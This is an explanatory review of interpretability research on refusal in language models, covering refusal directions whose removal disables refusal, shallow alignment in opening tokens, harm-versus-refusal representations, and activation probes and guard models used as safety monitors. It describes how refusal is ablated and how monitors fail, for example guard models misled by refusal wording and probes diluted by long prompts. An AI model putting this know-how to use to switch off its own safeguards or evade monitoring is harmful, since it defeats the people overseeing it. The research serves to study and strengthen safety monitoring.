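To test for an effect on behavior, Nakamura removed the leading directions of the template-matched change from the layers between 45% and 70% of the way up the network and counted refusals on 100 new harmful requests. Removing three directions cut the refusal rate from 0.99 to 0.00 in Gemma, from 0.96 to 0.54 in Qwen and from 0.97 to 0.80 in Llama. Removing three random directions left the rate at 0.94 or higher in every model.

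In Gemma, one direction was already enough to end nearly all refusals. The other two models needed more:

| Directions removed | Refusal rate, Llama | Llama, random directions | Refusal rate, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The directions that carry the most variation are not always the ones that cause refusal. In Llama, removing only the strongest direction lowered the refusal rate to about 0.85, but removing only the second strongest left it at 0.99. Nakamura also found a higher refusal rate after removing five directions than after removing three. With 100 requests, some of that difference could be chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates overlap slightly.

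The scoring may also be inaccurate. Nakamura counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of 15 keywords. According to the paper, a language model judge agreed with this method on all 150 Llama answers it checked. But the paper also describes seven answers that contained a refusal keyword and still gave harmful help, which is hard to reconcile with perfect agreement. If the keywords misclassified such answers, the true refusal rates after removal are lower than the table shows.

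It is doubtful that Llama's refusal is sturdier than Gemma's, despite its slow decline. The slow decline may have more to do with the choice of directions and layers than with how hard Llama's refusal is to disable. In a small 2026 replication of the Arditi experiment on the same Llama model, removing one refusal direction from every layer ended nearly all refusals on 100 harmful requests. Nakamura ranked directions by how much training changed the activations along them, and the main test covered only the middle layers. When Nakamura widened the band to layers from 30% to 85% of the way up, removing 20 directions ended refusal completely.

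The replication also tried using a separate refusal direction for each layer. Removing these directions from every layer except layer 12, which had supplied the best single direction, stopped refusal as well as removing them from all 32. Leaving layer 12 intact did not preserve refusal, as it would have if that layer were a backup. This counts against the author's interpretation that refusal is redundant across layers.

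### Smaller directions around the main one

Since Nakamura's comparison covers all of post-training, it can't isolate the effect of safety training. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, came closer by taking Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was already a chat model, and training it further to refuse adversarial prompts. They then looked for the linear formula that best predicts the new activations from the old ones:

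activation after ≈ W × activation before + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. The leading directions of W − I therefore show what training altered.

After fine-tuning on example refusals, the effective rank of this change was 1 throughout the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20, and fell back to 1 at the last layer. When Pan and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the effective rank kept rising through the last layer. The number of directions depends on the training method as well as the behavior.

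The dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it at layer 25 ended the fine-tuned model's refusals. Smaller directions at right angles to it responded to other features of a prompt, such as fictional framing or role play. Removing one of these stopped the model from refusing one style of adversarial prompt, but it still refused others. When Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the smaller directions but left the strongest ones alone, activations also moved along the dominant direction and the model refused less often, which suggests that the smaller directions influence the dominant one.

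The refusal direction also depends on the reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate refusal directions for 11 categories of prompt, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions with missing information, and requests for things a model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety-related categories were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or unsupported requests.

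Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on refusal. The model refused more of the prompts it should refuse, along with more of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied, with some directions producing warnings about illegality and others producing short expressions of confusion or reminders that the model isn't human. Joad and colleagues compare the shared effect on refusal to a single control knob. Their figures for each category are weak evidence for this, because they added the directions so strongly that Gemma refused at least 93% of the harmless prompts in every case, which left little room for differences. But they also report the same trade-off at lower strengths.

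Removing directions gave less consistent results. On a mixed pool of requests from all categories, removing the direction for one category stopped from 0% to 74% of refusals, depending on the category and the model. Removing a direction computed from all the categories together stopped 70% to 87%. This suggests a large shared component that most single-category directions capture poorly. Puzzlingly, the paper reports that removing the main safety direction made refusals of safety-related prompts collapse, but removing it stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals on the mixed pool.

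Joad and colleagues analyzed the directions with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. They found a core of features that all 11 categories share and a long tail of features tied to particular topics or styles. Directions built from these features closely matched the original ones, with average cosines of about 0.85 to 0.97. Directions that look different can therefore be different combinations of largely the same features. All three models in the study have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they make no claim about much larger models.

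### Cones of refusal directions

Subtracting two means can't show how many directions would disable refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used optimization to search for directions that disable refusal when removed, cause refusal when added, and otherwise change the model's answers as little as possible.

They then searched for whole regions of such vectors. A region of this kind is a cone if it contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions with weights of zero or more:

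r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λ ≥ 0

With n = 2, the cone is the quarter of a plane between b₁ and b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. But as the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions they sampled from a cone had only a weak effect, especially in smaller models.

Removing a single well-chosen direction from a five-dimensional cone can disable refusal while the other four dimensions remain, so the five dimensions are not five separate safeguards. A larger cone offers more ways to switch refusal off.

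Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction, activations in later layers extended less along a second one exactly perpendicular to it. Removing the second had the same effect on the first. A probe perpendicular to the refusal direction may therefore still lose some of its signal when that direction is removed, if the probe reads a later layer.

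They therefore defined a stricter kind of independence. Two directions are independent in this sense if removing either one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer. They found several directions that nearly met this standard and still affected refusal much more than random directions did, though each additional direction had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the ordinary refusal direction did. Combining ordinary refusal directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

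This is the best evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism. As the paper acknowledges, the search optimized every direction toward the same target answers, so it may have missed mechanisms that work differently. Adversarial prompts could reduce how far activations extended along one of the directions, so the directions are not just artifacts of the search method.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

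All these results leave open whether the directions also serve purposes other than safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with up to about 7 billion parameters, mostly by examining weights instead of activations. They found the leading directions of the weight changes that turn a base model into a chat model. Then they fine-tuned the chat model on new data and kept only the part of the new weight changes along those directions.

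Keeping the leading directions strengthened both useful skills and harmful behavior. If these directions were specific to safety, keeping them should have affected harmful behavior more. In one experiment, the new data was 80% math problems and 20% harmful answers. For the smallest Qwen model, keeping the leading half of the directions led to 55% accuracy on math and a harmfulness score of 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 52% and 1.68 for the same number of random directions. Any change along the leading directions seems to have a large effect. However, the differences are small, and they nearly vanish in some of the other models.

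Ponkshe and colleagues also ran math problems and two sets of harmful prompts through the models and measured how much the main directions of variation in the activations overlapped. The overlap between the two harmful sets was not consistently greater than their overlap with the math problems. They conclude that safety alignment is not linearly separable in language models.

That conclusion does not rule out detecting harm with probes. Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless prompts both vary widely along the same 100 directions, and their means differ along a 101st direction in which neither varies much. The main directions of variation then overlap almost completely, yet a linear probe can separate the two groups perfectly. The study does show that a developer can't isolate safety by finding the directions in which a model changed most. Nakamura's shared shift suggests the same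 problem in activations, since it appears on both harmful and harmless requests.

### Concentration in the opening tokens

The studies of activations mostly read them at the end of the prompt or the start of the answer, which is also where safety training has most of its effect on the text. Qi and colleagues found that the difference between chat and base models fades after the first few tokens of a harmful answer. They also found that, on 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat started its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time.

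Qi and colleagues then forced base models, which had no safety training, to start their answers with a refusal. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% for Llama-2-7B and from 85% to 1% for Gemma-7B. Base models can evidently continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making the first few words of a refusal more likely. The researchers link this shortcut to several known ways of defeating refusal.

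Two later papers try to explain why training takes the shortcut. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a model learns little from a token it already expects. In standard training, the push toward the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A base model rarely opens with "I cannot", so p is close to 0 and the push is close to its strongest. Later in the refusal, p is higher and the push is weaker.

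The proof assumes that p gets very close to 1 at later tokens. In measurements on two Llama base models, p rose sharply after the opening but leveled off around 0.5, where the push is still half of its maximum. The effect is probably real, but too weak to explain by itself why later tokens change so little. Another likely factor is that refusals tend to share their opening words and then diverge, so the pushes on the opening reinforce each other across examples.

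Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that the first tokens of an answer receive training signal from many positions because they influence every later prediction, while later tokens receive a weaker signal. They also found that the tokens the base model still favored more than the chat model did in harmful contexts were mostly punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, with few explicitly harmful words. As in Nakamura's comparison, much of the difference between a base model and its chat version relates to formatting.

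Neither explanation makes the pattern inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training examples in stages roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe answers compared with standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes a short assessment before deciding how to respond. The change from training is spread over that assessment and peaks near the decision.

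Where a monitor reads the signal also matters. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal assessment of safety is much clearer at the formatting tokens that open its turn than at the tokens of the answer. Reinserting these formatting tokens in the middle of an answer made the signal reappear there, and it was stronger the further the answer had progressed. A probe that reads only the latest word of an answer could therefore miss information that is easier to read elsewhere.

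### Several directions can still fail together

The measurements consistently show that post-training changes activations along few of the thousands of available directions, at least around the point where an answer begins. They also show that refusal involves more than one direction, though changing a single well-chosen direction can still control it in many open models. The counts range from 1 to about 80, largely because they measure different things. One direction is enough to disable refusal, while up to 80 are needed to describe how the effect of training varies between requests.

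None of these counts measures causal redundancy. Suppose refusal depends on three directions that each contribute 1 to a total, and the model refuses if the total exceeds a threshold:

| Threshold | No direction removed | One removed | Two removed | All three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| 1.5 | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| 0.5 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |

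All three models use the same three directions, which can be fully independent of one another. But with a threshold of 2.5, losing any one direction ends refusal, so there is no redundancy. With a threshold of 0.5, any one direction is enough to produce refusal even if the other two are lost.

Real requests would start at different distances above the threshold, so removing one direction would stop some refusals and removing several would stop more. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this with their independent directions in Gemma 2 2B. This additive effect is therefore good evidence of several mechanisms, but it doesn't show that any of them could sustain refusal alone.

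Directions can also be arranged in a chain. In the model that Pan and colleagues trained, many small directions fed into a dominant one, and removing the dominant one ended refusal regardless of what happened upstream. More directions at the start of such a chain may help the model recognize more kinds of adversarial prompt, but they add no protection at the end of it. A model can therefore have several refusal directions and still be fail-open, as Coalson and Hong found in four models. In Nakamura's small test network, equal effective ranks went with very different robustness, so the problem isn't specific to refusal.

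A direct test of redundancy would remove the most effective direction, find the most effective one remaining, and repeat, checking after each removal whether the model still refuses. Most published experiments stop once refusal has collapsed, or remove directions in order of how much variation they explain, which the Llama results show is the wrong order. They have also used open models that are small by current standards. Pan and colleagues expect the effective rank to grow with model size and with the variety of the training data, but more directions would not necessarily mean that the model could still refuse after losing the most effective one.

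## Whether recognizing harm and refusing are separate inside the model

A probe that reads the model's recognition of harm could keep working when refusal fails, but only if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known evidence that models do this.

### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

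Zhao and colleagues read activations at two tokens. One is the last token of the user's instruction, by which point the model has processed the whole request. The other is the last token of the prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn and just before the answer.

Since models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, the informative cases are the exceptions. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average the exceptions were closer to:

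| Exception | At the last instruction token | At the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations therefore group by harm at the first token and by the model's behavior at the second. Zhao and colleagues also examined neighboring tokens, and the last instruction token was the only one where activations grouped by harm in every model they tested.

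Zhao and colleagues subtract the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones, both taken at the last instruction token, and call the result the harmfulness direction. Arditi and colleagues had used the same subtraction at later tokens to find the refusal direction. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions. If probes along the two directions were applied to the same activation, removing the refusal direction would lower the harmfulness probe's score by only about a tenth as much as the refusal probe's.

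Token order also helps protect the reading at the last instruction token. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so changes at the later formatting tokens cannot affect that reading. An adversarial prompt still can, because everything an attacker writes comes at or before the last instruction token.

### Moving one direction without the other

Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests makes the model refuse them, so refusal alone can't show whether the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No":

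| Request | Unmodified model | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm in both cases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction triggers refusal without changing the model's judgment of harm.

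The second row makes it hard to infer from this test how the refusal direction affects the model's judgment of harm. Adding the direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", and it would be strange if pushing a model toward refusing a dangerous request made it judge the request harmless. A simpler explanation for both rows is that the refusal direction makes refusal-like words more likely, including "No". When a reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raised a related objection online, one of the researchers agreed that the direction may just elicit refusal words. The experiment is still good evidence that the two directions have different effects.

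The most important case for monitoring is when refusal fails. Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial prompts generally suppressed the refusal signal, while the harm signal stayed strong for some types of prompt. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harm signal, which matters to providers that let customers fine-tune their models.

*HARC* (2026), however, reports that adversarial prompts suppress both directions before the model starts its answer. But *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* describes a pattern of activations earlier in the refusal process that often persists when an attack suppresses the final refusal signal. A probe that reads early enough might therefore get a useful signal even from the refusal mechanism.

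### Testing a detector that reads harm

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It compares the activation h at the last instruction token with the harmful and harmless means at each layer:

score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful mean) − cos(h, harmless mean)]

Latent Guard flags a request if the score is zero or higher. It flagged 75% of the prompts that had used persuasion to get past refusal in Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta with 8 billion parameters, flagged 17.8%. Latent Guard was also good at recognizing that requests the model had wrongly refused were harmless. Zhao and colleagues describe the two detectors as competitive on other kinds of adversarial prompts.

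These figures depend on each detector's threshold. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They tested 38 ways of reading activations, including a rebuilt Latent Guard, on 15 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The test prompts were reworded versions of harmful and harmless requests, some with persuasive or adversarial framing.

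They first tested whether a monitor's score follows its own model's refusals. For two models A and B, they took the prompts that one refused and the other answered. They then calculated how well A's score identifies the prompts A refused, and did the same for B:

disagreement statistic = AUROC for A + AUROC for B − 1

If both scores measure only how harmful a prompt looks, they rank the prompts identically. Since A refused exactly the prompts that B answered, an AUROC of 0.7 for A would then mean 0.3 for B, making the statistic 0. A direct measure of each model's tendency to refuse scored 0.45 to 0.49 on this statistic. In this and related tests, readings at the last instruction token were largely independent of the model's own refusals, while readings at the last prompt token varied with them. This extends the central finding of Zhao and colleagues to many more models, although the tests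 can't rule out a tendency to refuse that all the models share.

But the independent signal did not detect harm very well. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs, trained on the same number of examples, ranked harmful prompts better than Latent Guard in every model. Stronger probes at the same token only matched classifiers trained on general-purpose text embeddings. At the same false-positive rate, the instruction-token reading caught fewer harmful prompts than refusal did. It also failed under persuasive framing, where Latent Guard had shown its biggest advantage in the original study.

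Readings at the last prompt token caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model's refusals caught 32%. However, the gain tracked the model's decision to refuse, and part of it came from hedged or unusually worded refusals that the researchers' keyword search had counted as answers.

Still, a monitor that catches less than refusal can be useful, since the two run together. Suppose refusal catches 32% of harmful prompts and a monitor catches 25% of them, independently of refusal. Together they catch

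32% + 68% × 25% = 49%

A second monitor that catches everything the model refuses plus another 12% has a much better detection rate, 44%, but combining it with the model's refusals still gives 44%. The first monitor would probably add more new false alarms, because its mistakes on harmless prompts would also be independent of the model's. A provider therefore needs to count both the new catches and the new false alarms, and to compare the probe with a simple text classifier.

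These experiments used fixed sets of prompts that weren't written to fool a harm probe, so they are weak evidence of how well such probes work against adaptive attackers. Mishra and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on activation monitors from their study.

### Harm directions before post-training

If the harm signal comes from pre-training, a monitor can use it even if safety training turns out to be narrow. Weng and colleagues had already separated harmful from harmless prompts in base models. In 2026, researchers traced the signal further back in Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used 39 saved versions of the model, from the random starting weights to the finished chat model, and computed a direction for each of seven kinds of harm.

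In the first tests, the directions reached an AUROC of about 0.9 even near the start of pre-training, when the network had learned almost nothing. This was probably because harmful and harmless requests contain different words, and even a random network gives different words different activations. When the researchers reworded the test requests, the AUROC in early versions of the model fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm. A direction for truthfulness, tested on a different dataset, started much lower and improved gradually.

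A better test created harmless requests by replacing the harmful content in harmful ones and keeping the sentence structure. On this test, the random network did little better than guessing, and accuracy rose during pre-training roughly as expected if the model was learning about harm. Directions taken from about step 80,000 of pre-training onward still worked on the chat versions, but those from the first 10,000 steps became much less accurate there.

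The largest single change in the harm directions came at the start of post-training, when the developers fine-tuned the base model on example answers. Adding directions from late pre-training to the chat model's activations affected refusal modestly, while adding directions from the post-trained versions affected it much more. This suggests that pre-training produces a usable representation of harm and post-training connects it more strongly to refusal. Subtracting the harm direction lowered refusal only modestly, so refusal probably has other inputs. The study was exploratory and covered one fairly small model, but together with the results of Weng and colleagues, it suggests that safety training is unlikely to create the harm signal from scratch.

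The seven directions never merged into one, and the direction for privacy violations stayed the furthest from the others. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do. A harm monitor may therefore be more independent of refusal, but it would have to cover several directions. Judging by the simple models, that makes detection with a single linear probe harder.

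### The same request through a tool

Many language models now act through tools, which are functions, such as editing a file or querying a database, that the model calls by writing a structured command. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters the same harmful requests with and without tools. The last column below shows how well a harm direction computed from ordinary conversations detects harmful requests in the tool setting:

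| Model | Refusal in conversation | Refusal with tools visible, told to answer in prose | Refusal when told to use tools | AUROC of conversational harm direction with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 40% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 64% | 61% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 74% | 54% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 73% | 30% | 0.91 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 85% | 78% | 0.83 |
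| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 79% | 67% | 0.88 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 54% | 45% | 0.87 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 83% | 79% | 0.76 |

Refusal fell in every model, and making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the drop, but the harm signal remained readable. When told to use tools, Llama-3.1-8B refused only a tenth of the requests, but the conversational harm direction had an AUROC of 0.81, and a direction computed from tool requests reached 0.89.

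Rodríguez and colleagues explain the gap as a change in the threshold for refusal. Models with tools were less likely to refuse at the same reading along the harm direction, especially when the reading was low. Suppose a model refuses when the harm reading exceeds 1 in conversation, or 3 when it has tools. With tools, it would carry out a request with a reading of 2, which it would refuse in conversation. A probe with a threshold of 1 would flag the request in both settings.

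A probe could help here, but an AUROC between 0.8 and 0.9 is too low for a monitor to work well alone. If scores followed the bell curves of the simple models, a probe with an AUROC of 0.81 would catch about 14% of misuse at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.89 would catch about 28%.

The harm signal also differs between conversation and tool use. The cosine between the conversational and tool-based harm directions ranged from 0.22 to 0.71, whereas two estimates within the same setting had a cosine of at least 0.94. In the seven models that route every token through the whole network (those without a mixture-of-experts design), disabling the neurons most closely tied to one setting weakened that setting's harm signal more than disabling the other setting's neurons did. A provider that runs agents should therefore test its probe on tool traffic, and probably train it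 on some.

Rodríguez and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with the work of Zhao and colleagues. Where they could estimate both directions, harm and refusal were closely aligned, with cosines at 76% to 97% of the highest value that estimation error would allow. The choice of token may explain much of the difference. Rodríguez and colleagues read both directions at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, while Zhao and colleagues read harm earlier, at the end of the instruction. A probe at the end of the prompt may therefore read something very close to refusal even if it was trained on harm labels.

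Recognizing harm and refusing can share a direction and still fail separately. If refusal fails because its threshold has risen, a probe along the shared direction with its own threshold keeps working. If a prompt instead pushes the activation back along that direction, both refusal and the probe can fail. In the tool results, refusal mostly fails in the first way, so they show that a harm probe can keep working through one important type of refusal failure, but not that it would keep working under an attack.

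The exact size of the gap is also in doubt, because Rodríguez and colleagues identified harmful tool use by looking for specific commands but used a language model to judge conversations. They also turned off the models' reasoning where possible, so the results may not carry over to agents that reason at length before acting.

### Whether one direction serves every language

Wang et al. found that a refusal direction computed from English works almost perfectly in other languages, but most of the 14 languages they tested have plenty of training text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

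The English refusal direction worked well in Belarusian, where removing it raised compliance to 99%. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik worked poorly in other languages, and removing them did not increase compliance even in their own. But adding the English direction cut compliance to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The mechanism that produces refusal seems to work at least partly in those languages, but harmful requests rarely activate it.

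Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found a similar pattern in 18 languages and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 8% of translated harmful requests in the languages with the most training text, and with more than 70% in the two groups of languages with less. Probes still detected harm with an AUROC of at least 0.85 in all but the group with the least training text. For Yoruba and Zulu, in that group, the probes were close to chance in the late layers. A harm monitor could therefore catch many of the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse in languages such as Hindi and Turkish, but in the languages with the least training text, monitoring and refusal may both fail because the model barely represents the harm.

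Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language, so their results don't show that one probe would work for all of them. The English harm directions were 40 to 65 degrees away from those of other languages, even well-represented ones, and close to 90 degrees away for the least-represented languages. A probe trained only on English could miss much of the signal that a probe trained on the language being monitored would find.

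The probe scores may also be too high. Each harmful request was paired with a harmless one of the same length and sentence structure, but the two contained different words, so a probe could separate them partly by vocabulary. Compliance in a language the model handles badly is also hard to interpret, because the model may fail to refuse a request it has misunderstood.

### Text monitors that respond to wording

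Both multilingual studies used WildGuard, an open text monitor, to judge whether the models had refused. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such monitors, often called guard models, can learn from their training data to confuse harm with refusal, even though they don't read the main model's activations.

WildGuard's training data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests and labels all of these refusals harmless. In a second dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. A guard model trained on such data can learn that an answer with refusal wording is harmless, even if the rest of it gives dangerous help.

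Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models on harmful answers with and without refusal wording. Adding this wording changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless for 38% of the 282 answers in one test set, while adding unrelated wording did so for less than 1%. Two guard models trained on more varied examples of safe answers changed their verdicts for only 5% to 6%, close to their rates for unrelated wording. Larger versions of the same guard model were usually less affected than smaller ones.

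The wording also led WildGuard to relabel about half of these answers as refusals. Nakamura's experiments showed that models can mix an apology with real help. If models in the multilingual experiments sometimes did the same, the true compliance rates could be higher than reported.

This weakness seems partly separable from the ability to recognize refusals. Feng and colleagues disabled between 0.7% and 8.6% of the attention heads and neurons in seven of the guard models. Refusal wording then changed the verdict on an average of 3.4% of harmful answers, down from 16.4%, and the models still recognized genuine refusals about as well as before.

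Guard models can also share a weakness with the main model because both respond to how bluntly a request is worded. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested this in Qwen3Guard, which flagged only 26% of a set of harmful requests. Moving its activations along a direction that represents blunt wording raised this to 91%, while random directions of the same strength left it between 26% and 28%. A bluntness direction computed from only harmless prompts raised it to 70% at the same strength and 96% at twice that strength. This was one intervention on one guard model, but it suggests how refusal and a separate text monitor could both miss a politely worded harmful request without sharing any activations.

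## Probes built for products: accuracy, cost and errors

Most of the experiments described so far used open models and a few hundred prompts. Three AI companies have tested probes on far more data because they wanted to run them in their products. Anthropic's probe for Claude, which Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Kramár and colleagues built Google DeepMind's probe for Gemini to detect help with cyberattacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Iris Cyber Probe, which does the same for Reflection AI's model Beam.

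The main attraction of probes is that they cost little to run. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every interaction with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of a service. Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used only text monitors, added 23% to the computation. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did about as well as a text monitor 2% of the size of the protected model, with almost no extra computation (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

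The three newer probes differ in what they read:

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 4, later 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Beam |
| Layers read | All | One, near the middle | One |
| Text covered | Requests and answers | Requests only | Requests, reasoning, tool calls and answers |
| How it combines tokens | Moving average | Highest average over any 10 tokens | Recurrent network |

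### From token scores to an alarm

A probe produces one score per token, so a long conversation yields thousands of scores that the monitor must combine into one decision. How it combines them matters a great deal. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, changing the probe's design cut the weighted error from 6.4% to 2.5%, while picking the best of 100 training runs of the same design typically cut it by only 0.3 percentage points.

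For each token, Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers into one long vector and apply a linear probe to it, which gives a score z. They then average over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't raise an alarm:

smoothed score at token t = (z at t + z at t−1 + … + z at t−15) / 16

Training such a probe is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange. Two conversations can open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% chance of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest smoothed scores:

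weight of token t = exp(smoothed score at t) / (sum of exp(smoothed score) over all tokens)

loss = sum over tokens of weight × error

The error is the usual cross-entropy, which is large when the probe is confidently wrong. Take an exchange with three smoothed scores, −3, 0 and 3:

| Smoothed score | Weight | Error if the exchange is harmful | Error if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.2% | 3.05 | 0.05 |
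| 0 | 4.7% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 95.0% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Weighted loss | | 0.09 | 2.93 |

A plain average would give a loss of 1.26 in both cases. With the weights, a harmless opening adds almost nothing to the loss when the exchange later turns harmful, but one confident alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot. This matches how the monitor works, since a single alarm blocks the rest of the answer. In Anthropic's tests, the weighting and the smoothing each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it the most.

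Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. When they tested the probes on prompts near the length limit, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the harmful prompts.

A probe that averages token scores can miss harmful content in a long prompt. If 100 harmful tokens score 4 each and every other token scores −1, the average is 1.5 in a 200-token prompt but −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful content. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, has the same problem, but only in longer prompts. If it gives each harmful token 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the 100 harmful tokens in the 900,000-token prompt still receive less than 2% of the total weight.

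Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents the dilution but creates false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt sets off a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise design. It passes each activation through a small neural network, computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens, and takes the highest of these averages. The probe can therefore flag a huge prompt that contains only a few harmful sentences, but one stray token usually isn't enough to trigger it.

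| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Highest 10-token attention average (chosen) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
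| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error covers several more test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently arrived at one that takes maximum scores. The difference between its design and the one the researchers chose is well within the noise.

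Alfano and colleagues gave their probe a memory instead. A small neural network first compresses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64. A recurrent network then updates 128 stored numbers at every token:

new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × new content

The current token determines the new content and g, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old memory to replace. The final score is a linear function of the memory. The probe has about 350,000 parameters. In principle, it can retain something the user said 50,000 tokens earlier, such as who owns the server the model is working on.

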